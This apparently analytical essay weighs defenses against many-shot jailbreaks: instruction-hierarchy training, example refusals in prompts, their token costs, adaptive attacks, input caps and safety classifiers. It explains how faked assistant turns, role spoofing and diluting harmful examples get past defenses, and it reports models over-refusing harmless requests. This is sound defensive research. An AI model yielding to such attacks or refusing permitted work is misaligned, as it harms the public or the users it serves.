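These OpenAI researchers built training tasks around simple rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model, with no safety training, writes a user message meant to make the model being trained break the rule. It tests and revises the message within a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained earns a reward for replies that keep the rule. The attacks get harder to resist during training because the attacker always works against the latest version of that model.

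This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. People who were paid bounties for making the model break its rules succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, and its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

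Some training tasks, such as those with a password that the system message says isn't confidential, penalized needless refusals. Leaving those tasks out lowered the average score on over-refusal tests from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The training also made text added to the prompt less useful. Repeating the developer's instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of capability. After hierarchy training, such additions brought smaller gains in robustness and larger losses of capability, and some made the model less robust. Developers therefore can't assume that the benefits of hierarchy training and a written reminder will add up.

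What a model learns also depends on the conflicts in its training data. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no cases in which two sources set entirely different goals. Adding such cases improved two open models on real-world tasks they had not trained on. Many-shot jailbreaks may be another gap, since neither of OpenAI's papers describes training on long runs of harmful demonstrations.

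### How well models obey the ranking

Independent tests have found large failures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, gave 13 models tasks such as extracting the verbs from a text. They then added a conflicting instruction from a lower-ranked source, such as a request to translate the text into Spanish. Here are the average scores for six of the models:

| Model | Ordinary request | Conflicting instructions |
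|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6% | 44.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.5% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3% | 14.0% |

GPT-4o's lead probably reflects OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. The models also followed an instruction more often when its wording was stricter, whatever its rank. Explaining the ranking in the system message made no noticeable difference.

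*Control Illusion* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did worse on another test, following the system message in only 40.8% of conflicts, slightly less often than GPT-4o mini. A model's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a different kind of conflict.

All of those models date from 2024, and newer ones still differ widely. Laddha and colleagues put a policy at the start of the prompt, in the system or developer message, and a conflicting instruction after it. Among replies that followed one or the other, gpt-oss-20b followed the policy 63% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 76%. Qwen 3 models followed it 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer text above user text, which may explain the difference, although the families differ in other ways too. The smaller gpt-oss model also often took no action, and when those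 replies are counted, it followed the policy only 35% of the time.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into three groups. Some favor the system message, some favor the user, and the rest favor neither. A developer can't assume a system message has special authority without testing the model.

Models do worse when there are many ranks. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of 13 models scored 42.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%. By contrast, OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. This matters less for many-shot jailbreaks, which usually involve only a developer and a user.

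### One attack against both defenses

Suppose a developer puts 20 refusals in the system message. An attacker then sends 200 harmful demonstrations and a harmful question in one user message. As in the earlier comparison of counting rules, the undefended model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer with no demonstrations and a 50% chance after about 21 harmful ones.

If an example counts the same whoever supplied it, the refusals raise the number of demonstrations the attacker needs from 21 to about 41 under simple counting. If each side's evidence grows separately as the square root of its number of examples, the attacker needs about 82. An attacker with 200 demonstrations has more than enough in both cases.

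Suppose that hierarchy training makes the evidence in user messages one-tenth as strong (an invented figure, since nobody seems to have measured such a discount). The attacker then needs about 410 demonstrations under simple counting. Under the square-root rule, the attacker needs about 8,200, because it takes 100 times as many examples to make up for a tenfold discount. The attack with 200 demonstrations therefore fails under either rule.

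A longer attack could still succeed. About 2,900 demonstrations fit in a million-token context window, which is enough to overcome the discount under simple counting but not under the square-root rule. In both cases, the refusals offset at least ten times as many harmful demonstrations as before.

Context ignorance is meant to make the model ignore the attacker's demonstrations entirely, rather than just give them less weight. A model that did this would respond only to the developer's refusals and a single harmful question. Adding demonstrations would then make no difference, so the slope would be zero.

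But a model shouldn't ignore every example a user supplies. The library visitor who pastes in ten answers in rhyming couplets may want a reply in rhyme. To resist attacks and still follow harmless examples like these, the model has to recognize which examples conflict with a higher-ranked source of instruction.

### Examples are not commands

A harmful demonstration shows an assistant complying with a request but doesn't instruct the model to do anything, so the model may find no low-ranked instruction to reject. The question at the end of the attack is an instruction, and a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would refuse it. But the demonstrations may change how the model interprets the whole conversation without appearing to challenge a rule.

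The same problem affects the developer's refusals, since twenty refusals only imply a rule against helping with crimes. A written rule removes harmful replies from the set that Guo and colleagues describe, and no user message can restore them. A developer who relies on a hierarchy should therefore write the rule out, even if the refusals stay in the prompt as illustrations.

OpenAI's published rules also give explicit instructions priority over implicit ones of the same rank, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Later instructions override earlier ones only if that doesn't settle the conflict. If examples count as implicit instructions, a stated rule should override any number of them, even when both come from the same source.

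The hierarchy would cover harmful demonstrations if "instruction" were defined more broadly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines an instruction to include any expectation about behavior that a message communicates in context. Under that definition, two hundred replies that comply with harmful requests could amount to an instruction to keep complying. Experiments would be needed to show whether a model trained mainly on explicit conflicts treats them that way.

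Camassa and Shiller come close to testing this by setting a user's instruction against a pattern in earlier assistant turns. The 2024 proposal ranks the user above the assistant's earlier output, so a model that applied the ranking to patterns would follow the instruction. Some models almost always followed the instruction, but others almost never did.

### Faked assistant turns

Harmful demonstrations in faked assistant turns officially rank below the user's messages, but they may influence the model more in practice. The model may treat them as its own earlier replies, and a sensible assistant is usually consistent from one reply to the next.

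*IHEval* tests a small version of this problem. The system message set a formatting rule, and the final user message was compatible with it. As more of an earlier exchange broke the rule, the models' average score fell from 79.6% to 68.9% and then to 59.5%. GPT-4o's score fell from 86.8% to 73.2%. A single bad exchange reduced compliance with a top-ranked rule, and a many-shot attack contains hundreds. But that exchange included a conflicting user instruction as well as an assistant reply, so the fall isn't due to the assistant's text alone.

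The official label doesn't always determine how a model ranks text, either. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker more by style than by label, so text that imitates a role can gain that role's authority. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models use both content and formatting to identify the source of text, and that recent frontier models still attribute text to the wrong source.

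An invented dialogue inside a user message may therefore affect the model partly as if it were the assistant's own history. Stripping real role tags from the message wouldn't entirely prevent this. A hierarchy can reduce the weight of an attacker's text only if the model identifies the text as the attacker's.

### Evidence from many-shot attacks

No published test seems to compare many-shot jailbreaks on the same model before and after hierarchy training. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report one.

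Results for finished models are mixed. GPT-OSS-20B resisted harmful demonstrations better than the three other open models in Dai and Patel's study, but GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to them in tests by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues. OpenAI made both models and uses hierarchy training, so that training doesn't seem to guarantee resistance. However, the two studies used different attacks, and we can't separate the effect of hierarchy training from that of each model's other safety training.

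OpenAI has released the *IH-Challenge* dataset, so outside researchers could run the missing test. They could train an open model on the data and attack it before and after training with 8 to several hundred harmful demonstrations. They should run each attack with a written safety policy in the system message, with example refusals in its place, and with neither. If the hierarchy works only on explicit rules, the training should make the policy much more effective but the refusals only slightly more so.

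### Do refusals gain force in a system message?

For harmless tasks, it seems to make little difference whether a developer's examples are in the system message or the user message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models with the same five demonstrations in different parts of the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy was 69.5% with the demonstrations at the end of the system message and 68.7% at the start of the user message, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because these two positions are adjacent, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the message's role.

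The position of the demonstrations mattered much more. Accuracy fell to 45.2% when they came after the question, which was still above the 33.6% with no demonstrations. SafeEnd's refusal worked best in that position, so refusals and examples that teach a task may work best in different places.

Cobbina and Zhou's prompts contained no conflicts, so ranking the sources of instruction could not have affected the results. Laddha and colleagues tested prompts with conflicts, putting the same labeled policy either in a user message or in a real system or developer message. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time if it was in the developer message and 54% to 63% of the time if it was in a user message.

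When the policy came first, the effect of the role varied with the task. On gpt-oss, the developer role raised the policy's success rate by 11 to 14 percentage points in formatting tasks, and by 19 to 26 points in tasks about the order of steps or whether to refuse an action. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, it lowered the rate by 11 to 14 points. The developer message also contained the tool descriptions, which may have interfered with the policy. On every Qwen model, a policy that came first did worse overall in the system message than in a user message.

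Those policies were short instructions. Nobody seems to have tested how well the same refusals counter harmful demonstrations when placed in system, developer, user or assistant messages. If demonstrations behave like instructions, putting refusals in the developer role should make them more effective on models such as gpt-oss, especially late in the prompt, but putting them in the system role might make them less effective on Qwen.

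The developer also has to choose between giving example refusals a high rank and making them look like the assistant's own behavior. Wei and colleagues presented their refusals as earlier turns of the conversation, which look like the assistant's own behavior but officially rank below the attacker's message. Refusals quoted inside a system message rank higher, but the model may treat them as descriptions of an assistant rather than things it has said.

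## The cost of longer defenses, and attackers who adapt

A developer pays for safe demonstrations on every request, wherever they appear in the prompt. A few example refusals cost little, but keeping up with an attacker who can send hundreds of harmful examples costs much more, especially since the attacker can wait to see the defense before deciding how many to send.

### What the examples cost

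Suppose a service handles a million requests a day with Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, input costs $8 per million tokens, or $0.20 per million for text that the company has already processed and stored, which is known as cached input. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, dates the $8 price to November 9, 2026, when it came down from $10. The model's context window holds a million tokens, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists it. If each safe demonstration takes 150 tokens, enough for a request and a refusal of a few sentences, the added costs are:

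| Safe demonstrations | Tokens per request | Share of the context window | Cost per day, full price | Cost per day, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.015% | $1,200 | $30 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 0.3% | $24,000 | $600 |
| 200 | 30,000 | 3% | $240,000 | $6,000 |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 30% | $2,400,000 | $60,000 |

If a typical request has 1,000 tokens of other input and gets a 500-token reply, the service pays $28,000 a day before adding any refusals. Twenty cached refusals would add about 2% to that bill, 200 would add about 21%, and 2,000 would more than triple it. Without caching, even 20 refusals would nearly double it.

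Matching the longest attack on Claude 2.0 one for one takes about 200 refusals. The more optimistic square-root estimate is about 95, which costs $2,850 a day with caching. A large company could afford either. The bigger problem is that refusals at the start of the prompt have been less effective in experiments than either estimate predicts.

Costs are lower with cheaper models but follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens, so 200 refusals would cost $3,000 a day at full price and $300 with caching. But Haiku's rates are five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Adding about 670 refusals would make every request exceed that threshold, and the developer would pay the higher rates for the user's text and the model's reply too.

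### Why text after the question costs more

A model's processing of each token depends on everything before it, so a provider can reuse stored work only up to the first token that differs between prompts. Fixed refusals that a developer puts at the start of every prompt therefore qualify for the discount, but the same refusals placed after the user's question do not, because the question varies.

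Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's main programming interface places one type of developer instruction after the rest of the input. OpenAI charges full price for those instructions on every request, even when the developer repeats them word for word.

On Fable 5.2, a token after the question costs forty times as much as a cached one at the start, so one 150-token refusal at the end would cost as much as forty cached refusals of the same length at the start. The refusal at the end could still be better value, since SafeEnd's single refusal protected Llama-3.1-8B far better than ten refusals at the start. SafeEnd's two lines are also short, at roughly 30 tokens, and would cost about $240 a day.

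A few refusals at the start can even save money. Anthropic doesn't cache anything shorter than 512 tokens on Fable 5.2, so a developer with a 250-token system message pays full price for it, $2,000 a day. Adding two 150-token refusals brings the total to 550 tokens, which is long enough to cache and costs about $110 a day. The saving disappears if the opening changes from one request to the next, for example by including the time of day.

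### Who pays for a longer contest

Attackers pay only for the attacks they send. The longest attack on Claude 2.0 used 70,000 tokens, which would cost 56 cents at Fable's full price. Doubling its length would cost another 56 cents, while a developer who responded by adding 200 more example refusals would pay another $6,000 every day. Attackers can also get the caching discount by reusing the same demonstrations with different questions. On a free or flat-rate product, the developer also pays for the attacker's tokens.

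The imbalance depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of the million daily requests are attacks, 200 cached refusals cost the developer $60 per attack. If 10,000 are, the cost is 60 cents per attack, about what the attacker pays. Even $60 could be worth spending to stop someone from getting help with a weapon, if the refusals work.

### Delays, and the alternative of training once

Wei and colleagues found that two refusals increased Vicuna's running time by about 2% and GPT-4's by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues measured the added time in seconds, on Llama-3.1-8B with an attack of 64 demonstrations:

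| Defense | Added time per request | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeEnd, one refusal at the end | about 0.05 s | none |
| Ten refusals at the start | about 0.3 s | none |
| Filter for improbable text | about 0.9 s | none |
| Goal Prioritization, which ranks five candidate replies | about 7.5 s | none |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | none | 4.2 hours |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | none | 5.5 hours |

The slower prompt defenses gave little more protection than ten refusals did. On HarmBench, the many-shot attack succeeded 56.5% of the time with the filter, 52.0% with Goal Prioritization, and 55.0% with the ten refusals.

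Over a million requests, a delay of 0.3 seconds each adds up to 83 hours of processing, and a delay of 0.05 seconds adds up to 14 hours. By that measure, MUSE's training would take less time than the total delay ten refusals add over two hours of traffic. The comparison is rough because training can use several chips at once and a server can handle many requests together. Caching would also remove most of the delay from refusals at the start. The training time doesn't include the work of collecting the data and testing the result, which a developer has to repeat for each new model.

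Those ten refusals added an average of 0.03 seconds each. At that rate, 200 refusals at the start would add six seconds, and 2,000 would add a minute. A user would notice a six-second delay, so a long defense would need caching to keep responses fast as well as to lower the price.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusals at the start of a prompt can also make a model too cautious. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that safe demonstrations made Llama-2 refuse harmless requests to write a story. Those few cases are not enough to estimate a rate, but the problem can be serious. In Kim and Kim's experiment, base models refused many harmless requests when the prompt contained stock refusals. SafeEnd barely changed over-refusal in most tests, so the effect may depend on position or on the model.

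None of these experiments shows how over-refusal changes as a developer increases the number of example refusals from two to 200. A model shown 200 consecutive refusals might learn to refuse harmless requests too. Mixing in harmless questions with helpful answers would make the intended pattern clearer but use more tokens.

### Does a long prompt weaken refusals by itself?

A long defense could partly cancel its own benefit if models become less safe as prompts grow, whatever the prompts contain. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* offers some evidence that they do. The researchers filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text, then asked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models 50 clearly harmful questions.

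Attack success depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of harmful examples in it. Prompts that reached full length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples gave broadly similar results. Ordinary questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models, and even meaningless dummy text raised the success rate.

The study doesn't show that 200 refusals would do the same, because its harmless examples showed an assistant answering questions, and none included a refusal. Most of the tests also told the model to play a malicious role. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length.

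Success also did not rise steadily with length. Under the malicious instructions, it typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. In contrast, Dai and Patel found that benign demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more of the harmful questions. Their attacks relied on harmful examples rather than a malicious role, which may explain the difference.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) by adding up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, though the paper gives the final figure as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

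So length can raise or lower refusal rates, and a higher rate isn't always an improvement. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so some of its new refusals may have come from a general decline in performance. Grok's score fell to zero. Padding before the task, where a fixed defense would go, did less damage than padding after it. Coherent text also did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano than random tokens.

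These are 2025 models, and newer ones may handle long prompts better. But 2,000 refusals would put 300,000 tokens in front of every question, so a developer would have to check that the model still performed well. Twenty refusals would add only 3,000 tokens, so length would be a much smaller concern.

### The attacker moves second

The developer has to choose a defense before any attack arrives. The attacker can then try different lengths, positions and wordings, and keep whatever works. If S(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defense d, the best the developer can do is

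min over d of [ max over a of S(d, a) ]

The developer should judge each defense by the strongest attack against it, and choose the defense against which that attack succeeds least often. In Wei and colleagues' test on Vicuna, attacks with one, five and ten harmful demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time on average against a defense of two example refusals. But an attacker who can choose the number of demonstrations will use ten, so the relevant figure is 56%. It could be higher with a larger context window, which leaves room for more demonstrations.

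Attackers can also try again, so a low success rate on single attempts doesn't guarantee safety. If a defended model gave a harmful answer 4% of the time and every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some questions however the attacker words them.

Wei and colleagues also tested what happens when an attack takes the defense into account. They used two automated methods that search for text to make a model comply, and they ran each search with the defense already in the prompt. These are the average success rates on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen:

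| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 67% |
| Written reminder | 55% | 64% |
| One refusal | 48% | 56% |
| Two refusals | 40% | 44% |

Two refusals lowered the adapted attack's success rate only from 65% to 40%. When the researchers developed the same kind of attack on other models and transferred it, two refusals lowered its average success rate from 39% to 8%. Part of that difference comes from tuning the adapted attack to the target model, which made it stronger even with no defense. The gap between the two attacks also varied by model. With two refusals, the adapted attack succeeded 75% of the time on Vicuna and the transferred attack 4%, but on Qwen the rates were 24% and 21%.

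Refusals held up better than the written reminder in this test, whereas the reminder did better on Claude 2.0. Adding a second refusal also helped much more than it did against harmful demonstrations. But these attacks contained no demonstrations, and they required access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial products. The researchers also stopped each search after 100 steps, so an attacker who searched longer might do better.

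An attacker may not need to know the defense. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had refused harmful requests, and every model tested became substantially more likely to comply. In the longer conversations, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to roughly 45% by about the eleventh turn.

Those conversations began with the model's own refusals, in effect safe demonstrations that the developer didn't have to write, but these early refusals did not keep the model refusing. However, the study tested no added prompt defense and couldn't show that the accumulated text was the only cause of the decline.

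### Making the defense harder to predict

A developer could vary the refusals so that an attacker can't prepare for the exact text. With ten different sets, each would still appear in about 100,000 requests a day, often enough to stay in the provider's cache and keep the caching discount. Writing a new set for every request would lose that discount and raise the cost of 20 refusals on Fable from $600 to $24,000 a day.

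Varying the developer's examples should help most against attacks tuned to a particular prompt, such as an optimized string of characters. It should help much less against a many-shot jailbreak, which works by showing a consistent pattern and doesn't depend on the wording of the developer's refusals. An attacker can also look for a prompt that works against most of the sets of examples.

Choosing refusals to suit each request is more promising in one respect: in earlier tests, refusals matched to a known jailbreak worked far better than general ones. But the choice depends on the user's message, so the provider can't cache the chosen refusals in advance. Four matched refusals of 150 tokens would cost $4,800 a day on Fable, eight times as much as 20 fixed ones. Refusals matched to a many-shot jailbreak would be much longer and cost far more.

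Even if the system chooses refusals after seeing the message, the developer has to fix the rule for choosing them in advance. An attacker can then study how the system responds and write messages that lead it to pick examples that don't help the defense.

A developer could also save the long defense for suspicious requests. Adding 200 uncached refusals to 1% of requests would cost $2,400 a day, compared with $6,000 for adding cached refusals to every request. The selective approach is cheaper if fewer than one request in forty gets the defense. But the developer would need a better trigger than prompt length, since many legitimate prompts are long.

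### Limiting the attack or detecting it

Capping input length removes the attacker's main advantage. The library's chatbot could limit each conversation to 2,000 tokens, and few visitors would notice. That would fit only five demonstrations of the length used on Claude 2.0, although an attacker could fit more by shortening them. The cap has to cover the whole conversation, or the attacker can spread the demonstrations over several messages. A cap also saves money, unlike defenses that add text.

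A cap that low would make a service that reviews contracts or computer code useless. It also doesn't stop short jailbreaks. A cap suits products with a narrow purpose, where the developer knows how much text a normal user needs to send.

A separate classifier, a model that checks text for harmful content, can be cheaper than adding refusals. Using Claude Haiku 5.5 to screen a million 1,000-token messages a day would cost about $100 for reading the messages, plus a little for the classifier's instructions and replies. Twenty cached refusals on Fable cost six times as much. The classifier also doesn't have to answer the user, so harmful demonstrations are less likely to make it act like a compliant assistant.

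Classifiers that screen for unsafe content also miss more of it in long prompts. *LongGuard* (2026) tested them on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 tokens and found that the share of unsafe inputs they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as inputs got longer. Most of the loss came from dilution, meaning that the harmful text became a smaller part of the input. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the extra space, but only from about 85% to 68% when repeated unsafe text filled it.

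A standard many-shot jailbreak resembles the second case, because harmful examples fill most of the prompt. An attacker could hide them from the classifier among harmless examples, but this may weaken the attack on the main model. Dai and Patel found that three of their four models answered fewer harmful questions when the share of harmful examples was smaller. The developer can make hiding harder by screening the prompt in short pieces, or by screening the model's reply, which is usually much shorter than the attack.

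False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be, but they don't have to end in a refusal. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic automatically routes many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. A researcher with a legitimate question can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This lets Anthropic flag more borderline requests than it could if every false alarm led to a refusal.
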